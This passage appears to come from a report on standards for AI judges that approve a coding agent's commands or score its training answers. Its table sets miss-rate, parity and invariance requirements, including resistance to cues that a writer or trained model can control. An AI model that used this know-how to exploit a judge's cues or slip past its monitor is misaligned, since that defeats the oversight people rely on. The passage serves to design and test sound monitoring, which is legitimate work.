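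An overseer may have to meet more than one standard. For example, a judge that approves a coding agent's commands and also supplies its training rewards needs a low miss rate, and its judgments must not change in response to cues the agent can control. This invariance is never enough by itself, and every standard below also needs a limit on how many sound items the judge may reject.

| Situation | Standard | Example |
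|---|---|---|
| The judge replaces untrained readers on the same number of items, and mistakes are easy to reverse | Parity with lay people | Flagging fallacies in comments on the news |
| The judge replaces trained reviewers on the same number of items, and its errors overlap no more than theirs | Parity with experts in good working conditions | Checking the methods of submitted papers |
| The total number of misses matters, or one miss could do irreversible damage | A miss rate computed from the harm formula | Approving an agent's commands |
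| Later checks use similar models | A miss rate computed for the whole panel, with measured error correlations | Three AI judges reviewing the same code |
| Writers or training can adapt to the judge | Invariance to cues the writer controls, tested again after training | Scoring answers to train a model |
| People cannot reliably detect the flaws | A computed miss rate, measured on flaws with known answers | Checking the work of a system that outperforms experts |
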